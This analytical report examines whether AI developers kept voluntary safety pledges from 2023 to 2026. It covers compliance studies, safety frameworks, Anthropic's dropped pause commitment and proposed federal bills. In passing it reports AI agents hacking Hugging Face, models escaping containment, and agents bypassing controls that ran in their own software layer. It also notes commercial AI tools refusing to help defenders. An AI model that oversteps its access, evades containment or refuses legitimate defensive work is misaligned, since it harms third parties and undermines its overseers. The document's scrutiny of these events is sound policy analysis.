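The researchers relied on what companies said about themselves and did not inspect any laboratories, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that kept 24 of the 30 promises but wrote publicly about only 12 of those would score 40 percent. Another that kept 15 but published convincing statements about 24 would score 80 percent.

Companies may have kept promises without showing it publicly, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with excellent protection for its model weights may withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. They add that at least one company publicly met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The low marks for published safety evaluations are harder to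 excuse because companies had promised to publish them.

The researchers also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got its point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The score also doesn't measure whether the pledge changed anything, since a company may have been red-teaming its models already. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment at set intervals, for example six months after signing. They point to an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken.

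All of these findings cover conduct up to the end of 2024, when the flagship models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody appears to have reassessed the same promises since. Later assessments cover different companies and measure different things, so a score of 80 percent in one and a C+ in another does not necessarily mean that a company got worse.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

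The main promise made at Seoul, to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, is easier to check. Twenty companies had joined the pledge by then. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of them. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

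The number of failures is eight if those last two are included and six if they are not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, which is fair if the promise was a framework for severe risks, as the Seoul text indicates. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but neither had companies based in France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

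A company can publish a framework that promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments that other companies had already made.

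These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul pledge, which never required companies to match the safety standards of nuclear power stations, but one result is directly relevant to it. The signatories had agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, yet all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. They published the documents they had promised but left out much of the most important content, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

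### Grades from an independent panel

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, partly through a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a US-style letter grade, with an A worth 4 points. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points). OpenAI had 2.28 points and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

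The panel's findings on testing are more useful than its grades. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that developers sometimes paid their external testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This does not break the 2023 promise, which concerned public releases.

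The index is a weaker guide to whether companies kept their promises. It grades good practice, whether or not a company promised it. One indicator counts signatures on a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot trace how a result was reached, whereas Wang and colleagues published their 480 decisions. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's security breaches became known.

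### Models released before their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments, according to a later Fortune (2025) report.

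Google could partly defend the delay because it had described the release as a preview, and the July 2023 commitments require a report on each significant public release without setting a deadline. A literal reader could conclude that Google kept its promise three weeks late, or that it was not late because no deadline existed. But people were using the model during those weeks, when a safety report would have helped them most. Requiring the report "on or before the day of release" would have prevented the argument.

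OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks after launching it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a report existed. It published a model card the following month. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the commitments at Seoul, which included a promise to be open about risk assessments.

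In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose hacking ability it had rated "High" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law, including California's SB 53. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not.

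OpenAI both wrote the rule and interpreted it, at a time when it stood to lose from a stricter reading. Its reading may still have been correct. An outside body with the power to settle such questions before a release would have protected OpenAI as well as the public, because a favourable ruling from that body would have carried more weight than OpenAI's own.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

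A company can change a promise without breaking it if it said in advance that it might revise the policy, publishes the new version and follows it. People who relied on the old version may still feel cheated.

Anthropic made the most important revision so far with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. The first version, from 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. PC Gamer quotes its central sentence, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development. It did not depend on what anyone else did.

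The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers summarised the change as a move from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one, contingent on competitors. Anthropic also added duties to explain risks rather than to stop, including a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports with provision for external review.

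#### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had also hoped the industry would agree on the risks, but said this had not happened. In an interview quoted by Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

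The argument has some merit. A pause protects nobody if it only hands the lead to a less careful rival, and safety researchers at a company that has fallen behind would have weaker models to study. The old promise was also less absolute than many headlines implied, because the version that Stelling and colleagues scored already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had passed the same threshold.

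#### The critics' reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The critics have a good answer to the argument about competitors. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its promise to pause regardless of what they did was valuable because it covered the case in which they kept going. Every developer can also make this argument, and if each will pause only when the others do, none has to pause first. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges, some of them citing competitors.

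Anthropic handled its revision better than some rivals handled smaller ones. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had set its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at double the earlier pace, but replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. Anthropic published its reasoning at length, as the Seoul pledge calls for when a company revises its approach.

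### Whether a promise that its maker can rewrite binds

A policy of this kind binds a company until it publishes the next version. Employees and journalists can hold the company to the current text, and any retreat from it damages the company's reputation, as Anthropic's did. In California, SB 53 adds legal force.

A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and by then rewriting the promise is usually easier than keeping it. Anthropic gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April 2026, weeks after the revision. There is no evidence that the old policy would have stopped that release, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out because the company changed the rules before anyone could apply the old ones. The company has kept revising the policy since. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4, the ninth in about three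 years.

A company could make a binding promise and still revise it as it learns. It could agree that any weakening of the promise takes effect only after six months, or only for models it has not begun to train. The rules for models already in development would then stay fixed, and critics would have time to object before a change applied.

A joint pledge offers a different kind of protection because no single signatory can rewrite it. At Seoul, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The pledge contains no exception for competitors, so it is hard to reconcile with a pause that depends on what competitors do. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may call a risk tolerable when rivals already impose the same risk on the world. That reply is consistent with the pledge's wording,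 but under it the pledge would constrain companies very little.

### Which promises companies kept

How easy a promise was to keep explains the record better than how precisely it was worded. The promise to publish reports allows a fair comparison, because anyone can check whether a company has published something. All sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five published evaluations of severe safety risks, although the same commitment called for both.

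Precise wording did not make companies more likely to comply. The list of five risk areas is the most specific passage in the 2023 text, and only two companies could show that their testing covered it. Twelve got credit for "advancing AI safety research", a promise that many kinds of work would satisfy. Precise wording does make failures easier to see. METR could name the companies that had no framework, whereas Google's critics had to argue about what a late report meant.

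The evidence on outside checking is weaker, because the scoring cannot distinguish broken promises from promises kept in private. There are some signs that checking helps. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, both through their 2024 testing agreements. Google and xAI published their missing reports after journalists asked for them. But the companies that sign such agreements may be the ones most willing to share information anyway, and a report published after a launch comes too late to help anyone decide whether the launch is safe.

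Testing a model before release takes some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, while a pause could lose a company its market position. The record therefore gives reasonable grounds to expect that leading developers will give testers access, but much weaker grounds to expect that they will hold back a valuable model because of what the testers find.

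## How breaches affect trust in agreements and the decision to sign

Whether to trust a company's new promise about testing depends partly on what the company would lose by breaking it. A security breach can change how much it would lose, even if it has broken no promise, because people watch the company more closely afterwards and it has less of a reputation left to protect.

### When keeping a promise pays

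If no court will enforce a promise, its credibility depends largely on whether breaking it would cost the company at least as much as it would gain. Let p be the chance that someone finds out, L the company's loss if they do, and B the benefit of breaking the promise. The company has a financial reason to keep its word if

p × L ≥ B

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much the same way in 1968.

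Suppose a company has promised a full outside test of every new model. It could launch early and earn an extra $50 million by cutting one test short. If the public found out, the company would lose $400 million in contracts and customers. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | B | Does keeping the promise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little scrutiny | 10% | $400m | $40m | $50m | No |
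| More scrutiny | 20% | $400m | $80m | $50m | Yes |
| More scrutiny, but a breach has already damaged the company's reputation | 20% | $200m | $40m | $50m | No |
| The breach has also attracted investigators | 30% | $200m | $60m | $50m | Yes |

In the third case, the customers who cared most about safety left after the breach, so a broken promise can drive away fewer people. The chance of discovery at which the company breaks even on breaking its promise, B divided by L, rises from 12.5 percent before the breach to 25 percent after it. In the fourth case, the extra scrutiny more than makes up for the damaged reputation.

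A breach can therefore make a company's promises more or less credible. A breach might also raise L, because customers who forgive an accident may not forgive a broken promise that follows it. In a lawsuit, the first accident would also help show that the company knew about the danger.

Before July 2026, at least one kind of failure was very unlikely to be discovered. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. The six METR staff members now working inside Anthropic make a similar failure harder to hide, but the secrecy of the government's framework makes it easier.

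Companies that plan to sell shares to the public have more and more to lose from a scandal. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A scandal that took 1 percent off that figure would cost shareholders $20 billion, far more than the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. But investors who pay such a price expect the company to stay ahead of its rivals, so the company also gains more from cutting a test short. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he sees shareholder pressure as a risk to safety.

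This way of thinking works best for deliberate choices, and many of the summer's failures were not deliberate. OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June after misjudging an alert, and there is no sign that anyone was weighing the profit against the scandal. A larger penalty can't deter people from a mistake they don't know they are making, though it might push executives to write better rules for on-call staff.

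### Whether the breaches produced the new agreements

Several of the 2026 agreements predate the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack could not have produced them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Could the July breaches have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No |
| 2 June | Order 14409 | No |
| 27 July | The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry initiative | Yes, at least in part |
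| 31 July | The government's voluntary framework | It was already due by 1 August, though officials could have changed its terms |
| 29 September | The Accord | Yes |
| 15 October to mid-November | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the Accord | Yes |

An agreement that followed the attack was not necessarily a response to it. An earlier breach may also have influenced the agreements made before the attack, since outsiders had reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, before CAISI announced its new agreements. No public statement connects that breach to the agreements, and CAISI had been making such agreements since 2024.

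Members of Congress were also working on legislation before July. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, is dated 2 June. Its first title covers frontier AI governance and begins with CAISI.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced a bill for mandatory government testing on 21 July, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Warner's bill must have been drafted earlier, since it was part of a package that also covered data centres and competition. In his prepared speech, Warner warned against recognising a threat but failing to act "until after a crisis", apparently without knowing that the day's news would provide an example.

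The bipartisan Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act followed the attack two days later. Settra (2026), a policy newsletter, links the Act to that week's news that OpenAI's models had escaped.

The best evidence that the breaches shaped the Accord is its clause against unintended hacking, which no earlier joint pledge had. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far, which is a journalist's interpretation but a natural one. The signatories' remarks are weaker evidence of their motives. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, said "Safety is how trust is earned", but he could have said the same before the breaches.

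The link between breaches and agreements is clearer for the embedded evaluators. OpenAI first let METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, then made it one of four standing assessors. On 5 October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recalled the summer's incidents to introduce the idea of having outside experts investigate dangerous behaviour. It also identified the main drawback, that the companies still control access.

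### The Open Secure AI Alliance and later steps

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its nearly 40 founding members included Microsoft, Cisco and SpaceX, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. The membership list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to about 120, including Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face itself, but those three developers are still not on it.

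Members share open-source tools for protecting software and AI agents. For example:

- Nvidia contributed NOOA, a framework that makes agents' behaviour easier to test, trace and audit.
- The computer maker HPE works on technology that gives each agent a verifiable identity, so that a system can refuse agents it does not recognise.
- Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format for model weights that cannot carry hidden code.
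- Microsoft has a system in which several agents look for software flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance don't promise to submit models for testing, report incidents or accept an auditor, so the alliance is not a testing agreement and not much of a pledge. A member that did nothing would probably not be breaking a promise. A week after the launch, Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) noted that the group had announced no single platform, reference design or release schedule.

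Nvidia's reasons came from the attack on Hugging Face. During the attack, commercial AI tools refused to help analyse the evidence because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers to analyse and contain the attack. Nvidia concluded that defenders need powerful models they can inspect and run themselves. It asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions on them.

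The Hugging Face case supports Nvidia's argument about defensive tools, but it doesn't show that open models are safer overall, because attackers can use them too. It also doesn't show how OpenAI should have contained its own agents. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making the argument regardless of the attack, since customers who run open models themselves need chips. Muncaster adds that the Trump administration was considering restrictions on such models at the time, which made the attack a timely example for Nvidia.

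Some of the work must have started before the attack, since the alliance builds on existing projects at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts much of the world's open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says the foundation joined to encourage open tools that make AI systems secure. The industry had also formed alliances without such a crisis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) describes the Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members two years earlier included OpenAI and Anthropic.

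Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on liability "when an agent exceeds scope". The lack of liability rules is the more serious gap, because better defensive tools would not have settled who owed Hugging Face anything.

#### September's safeguards

*Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) describes the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia introduced in late September. One part, OpenShell, sets boundaries on what an agent can do. Another, Sentry, watches the agent from a separate processor that the agent cannot see, and is meant to stop it within milliseconds if it tries to cross those boundaries. Nvidia designed the platform after incidents in which agents bypassed controls that ran in the same software layer as the agents.

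Such a product doesn't commit anyone to anything, but it can make promises more credible. A company that breaks a promise to contain a model saves the money and time needed to build the containment, and that saving is part of B, the benefit of breaking the promise. If good containment is cheap to buy, B falls and a smaller threat is enough to make the company keep its promise. Nvidia's figures describe what the system is designed to do, and a determined group of agents like OpenAI's would be a much harder test.

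OpenAI took a more expensive step the same month by announcing that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and uses apps by itself, because the model was not secure enough. It also issued initial guidelines for training frontier models. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, so that the company has backup defences if a model tries something it shouldn't. The operational part suggests approvals, audits, ways to pause or roll back a training run, and "pre-mortems", in which staff argue in advance about how the run could go wrong.

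Holding back a finished model costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than signing an agreement. The cost was limited, however, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. By 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis had ranked Astra second among all models. OpenAI also chose to hold the model back itself, and no one outside the company could have required it to.

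### Groundwork for law, or a substitute

Some observers think companies use these pledges to build habits and standards that legislators can later adopt. Others suspect that companies offer them, and politicians accept them, to hold off binding law.

Some past events support the generous reading. The Seoul pledge made it normal for developers to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish and follow them. CAISI learned to test models under voluntary agreements, and the House draft of 2 June would write it into law. According to Basu, the Accord itself refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

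Industry leaders were also asking for rules. On 15 September, two weeks before the Accord, an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. These requests suggest that keeping Congress away was not the companies' only aim.

But a company can ask for federal regulation for selfish reasons. The previous day, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft under negotiation. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions), let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A developer facing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and lawsuits from several states might welcome even a fairly strict federal law that removed them.

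Some evidence also supports the suspicious reading. Discussing efforts such as Nvidia's alliance in July, John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are "trying to establish industry standards before governments step in". The remark fits both readings, though, because a company might set a standard early either to give legislators a model or to persuade them that no law is needed.

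President Trump's position is clearer. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he still opposed regulation. When the companies signed two weeks later, Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson joined the executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

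Both readings can therefore be right. An executive who wants a federal law may see the Accord as a first draft of one, while a president who doesn't want a law can use it to say that the problem is under control. The evidence that the administration meant the Accord as a substitute for law is considerably stronger than the evidence that the companies did.

#### The bill blocked on the day of the Accord

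On 29 September, the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. This account comes from Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

The coincidence is weak evidence that the Accord displaced a law. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner had planned to make a request on 24 September for a bill, apparently the same one, requiring safety tests before new models are released. If the Senate had kept to that schedule, the vote would have come five days before the Accord.

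Other bills were already in trouble. By 17 September the Senate had blocked a similar request from a Republican, John Kennedy, for an AI "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Hopes for a negotiated bill had also faded within three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. On the morning of the Accord, before anybody had signed it, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that a bill might not appear before the November election.

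The Accord could still have made it easier to leave the talks where they were. The evidence would be stronger if a senator who had supported a bill dropped it and cited the Accord as the reason. The companies did not expect the reprieve to last. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

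A better test of the companies' motives would be whether they support a bill that puts only the Accord's own terms into law: internal controls, outside audits and a board committee. A company that meant to keep its promises would lose little by supporting such a bill, and would even benefit because rivals that never signed would have to bear the same costs.

### What the federal bills would add

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. None of the proposals is law, but together they would supply most of what voluntary agreements lack.

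| Missing element | FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Sets up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Sets up evaluations; advanced models need approval before release | Sets up evaluations; places government evaluators inside companies |
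| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Liability | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would do the most to prevent a company from profiting by skipping a test. A company that can't release a model without approval can't earn the hypothetical $50 million by launching before the test is done, so B is close to zero and the regulator doesn't have to catch anyone afterwards. But like other rules tied to release, the Act would have missed July's research model, unless the new regulator could use its blocking power earlier.

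The SAFE AI Act best fits what happened in July. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the research model before the attack and perhaps noticed the earlier warnings. The Act's liability for unintended actions against third parties fits Hugging Face's situation almost exactly, and Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI had promised anything. But liability works only if victims learn of a break-in and who caused it, so the rule would also need a duty to report incidents.

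Trahan's bill is the mildest because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that could block a model but had no standard to apply would have to decide case by case, which would give officials much the same discretion that companies complained about in June.

The size of a penalty matters as well as its type. The Secure AI Development Act, one of Warner's July bills but not the one Cruz blocked, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) gives the penalty as at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available. At that minimum, a company that gained $50 million by skipping the step could sell the model for 500 days before the fines cancelled out the gain. Few frontier models stay competitive that long,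 so the regulator would need to charge far more than the minimum to deter such a company.

All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, unlike the September Senate draft. That makes them better for states and less attractive to companies that wanted one national rule. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, and until then safety would depend mostly on the voluntary promises.

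### Critics, staff and the price of signing

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. In *AISN #86* (2026), the Center reported that the statement had gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

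The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Their statement is therefore a real example of the loss, L, that a company can suffer for abandoning a promise. It came at a costly moment, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares, but nobody has shown that customers or investors left because of it.

Anthropic was an awkward target for criticism, though, because it had scored near the top in comparisons of companies' safety promises, and its main rivals had weakened their pause pledges too. A rival could conclude that promising little is safest, because nobody could then accuse it of breaking its word. Critics are right to penalize a company for dropping a promise, since promises would otherwise be worthless. But they would discourage fewer companies from making promises if they were equally hard on those that never made any.

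*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

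Staff are the most likely to notice a broken promise, so their willingness to speak raises the chance of discovery. The Axios report also shows that worried staff will talk to journalists, which executives should consider before cutting a test short. But staff who speak anonymously can't easily provide evidence that outsiders can check, and their fears don't establish that either company has broken a promise.

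They are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse of the models, but any promise that depends on a release would no longer cover them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and July's events support this. It added that it may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company named a condition under which it would definitely stop, so outsiders have no specific commitment to stop that they can hold either company to.

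Companies also have to decide whether to trust the government. On 4 August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging their risks (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators had a partisan reason to complain, but a company's lawyers could have raised much the same concerns. A developer that shares its model early hopes for predictable treatment in return, and Anthropic's experience in June makes such treatment harder to count on.

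Signing the Accord was probably easy. The terms were loose, and a frontier developer that refused so soon after the summer's break-ins would have had to explain why. A careless company could sign as readily as a careful one, so outsiders learn little from a signature about how careful a company is. They learn more when a company accepts evaluators who may publish what they find, because a company with worse controls has more to fear from letting them in.
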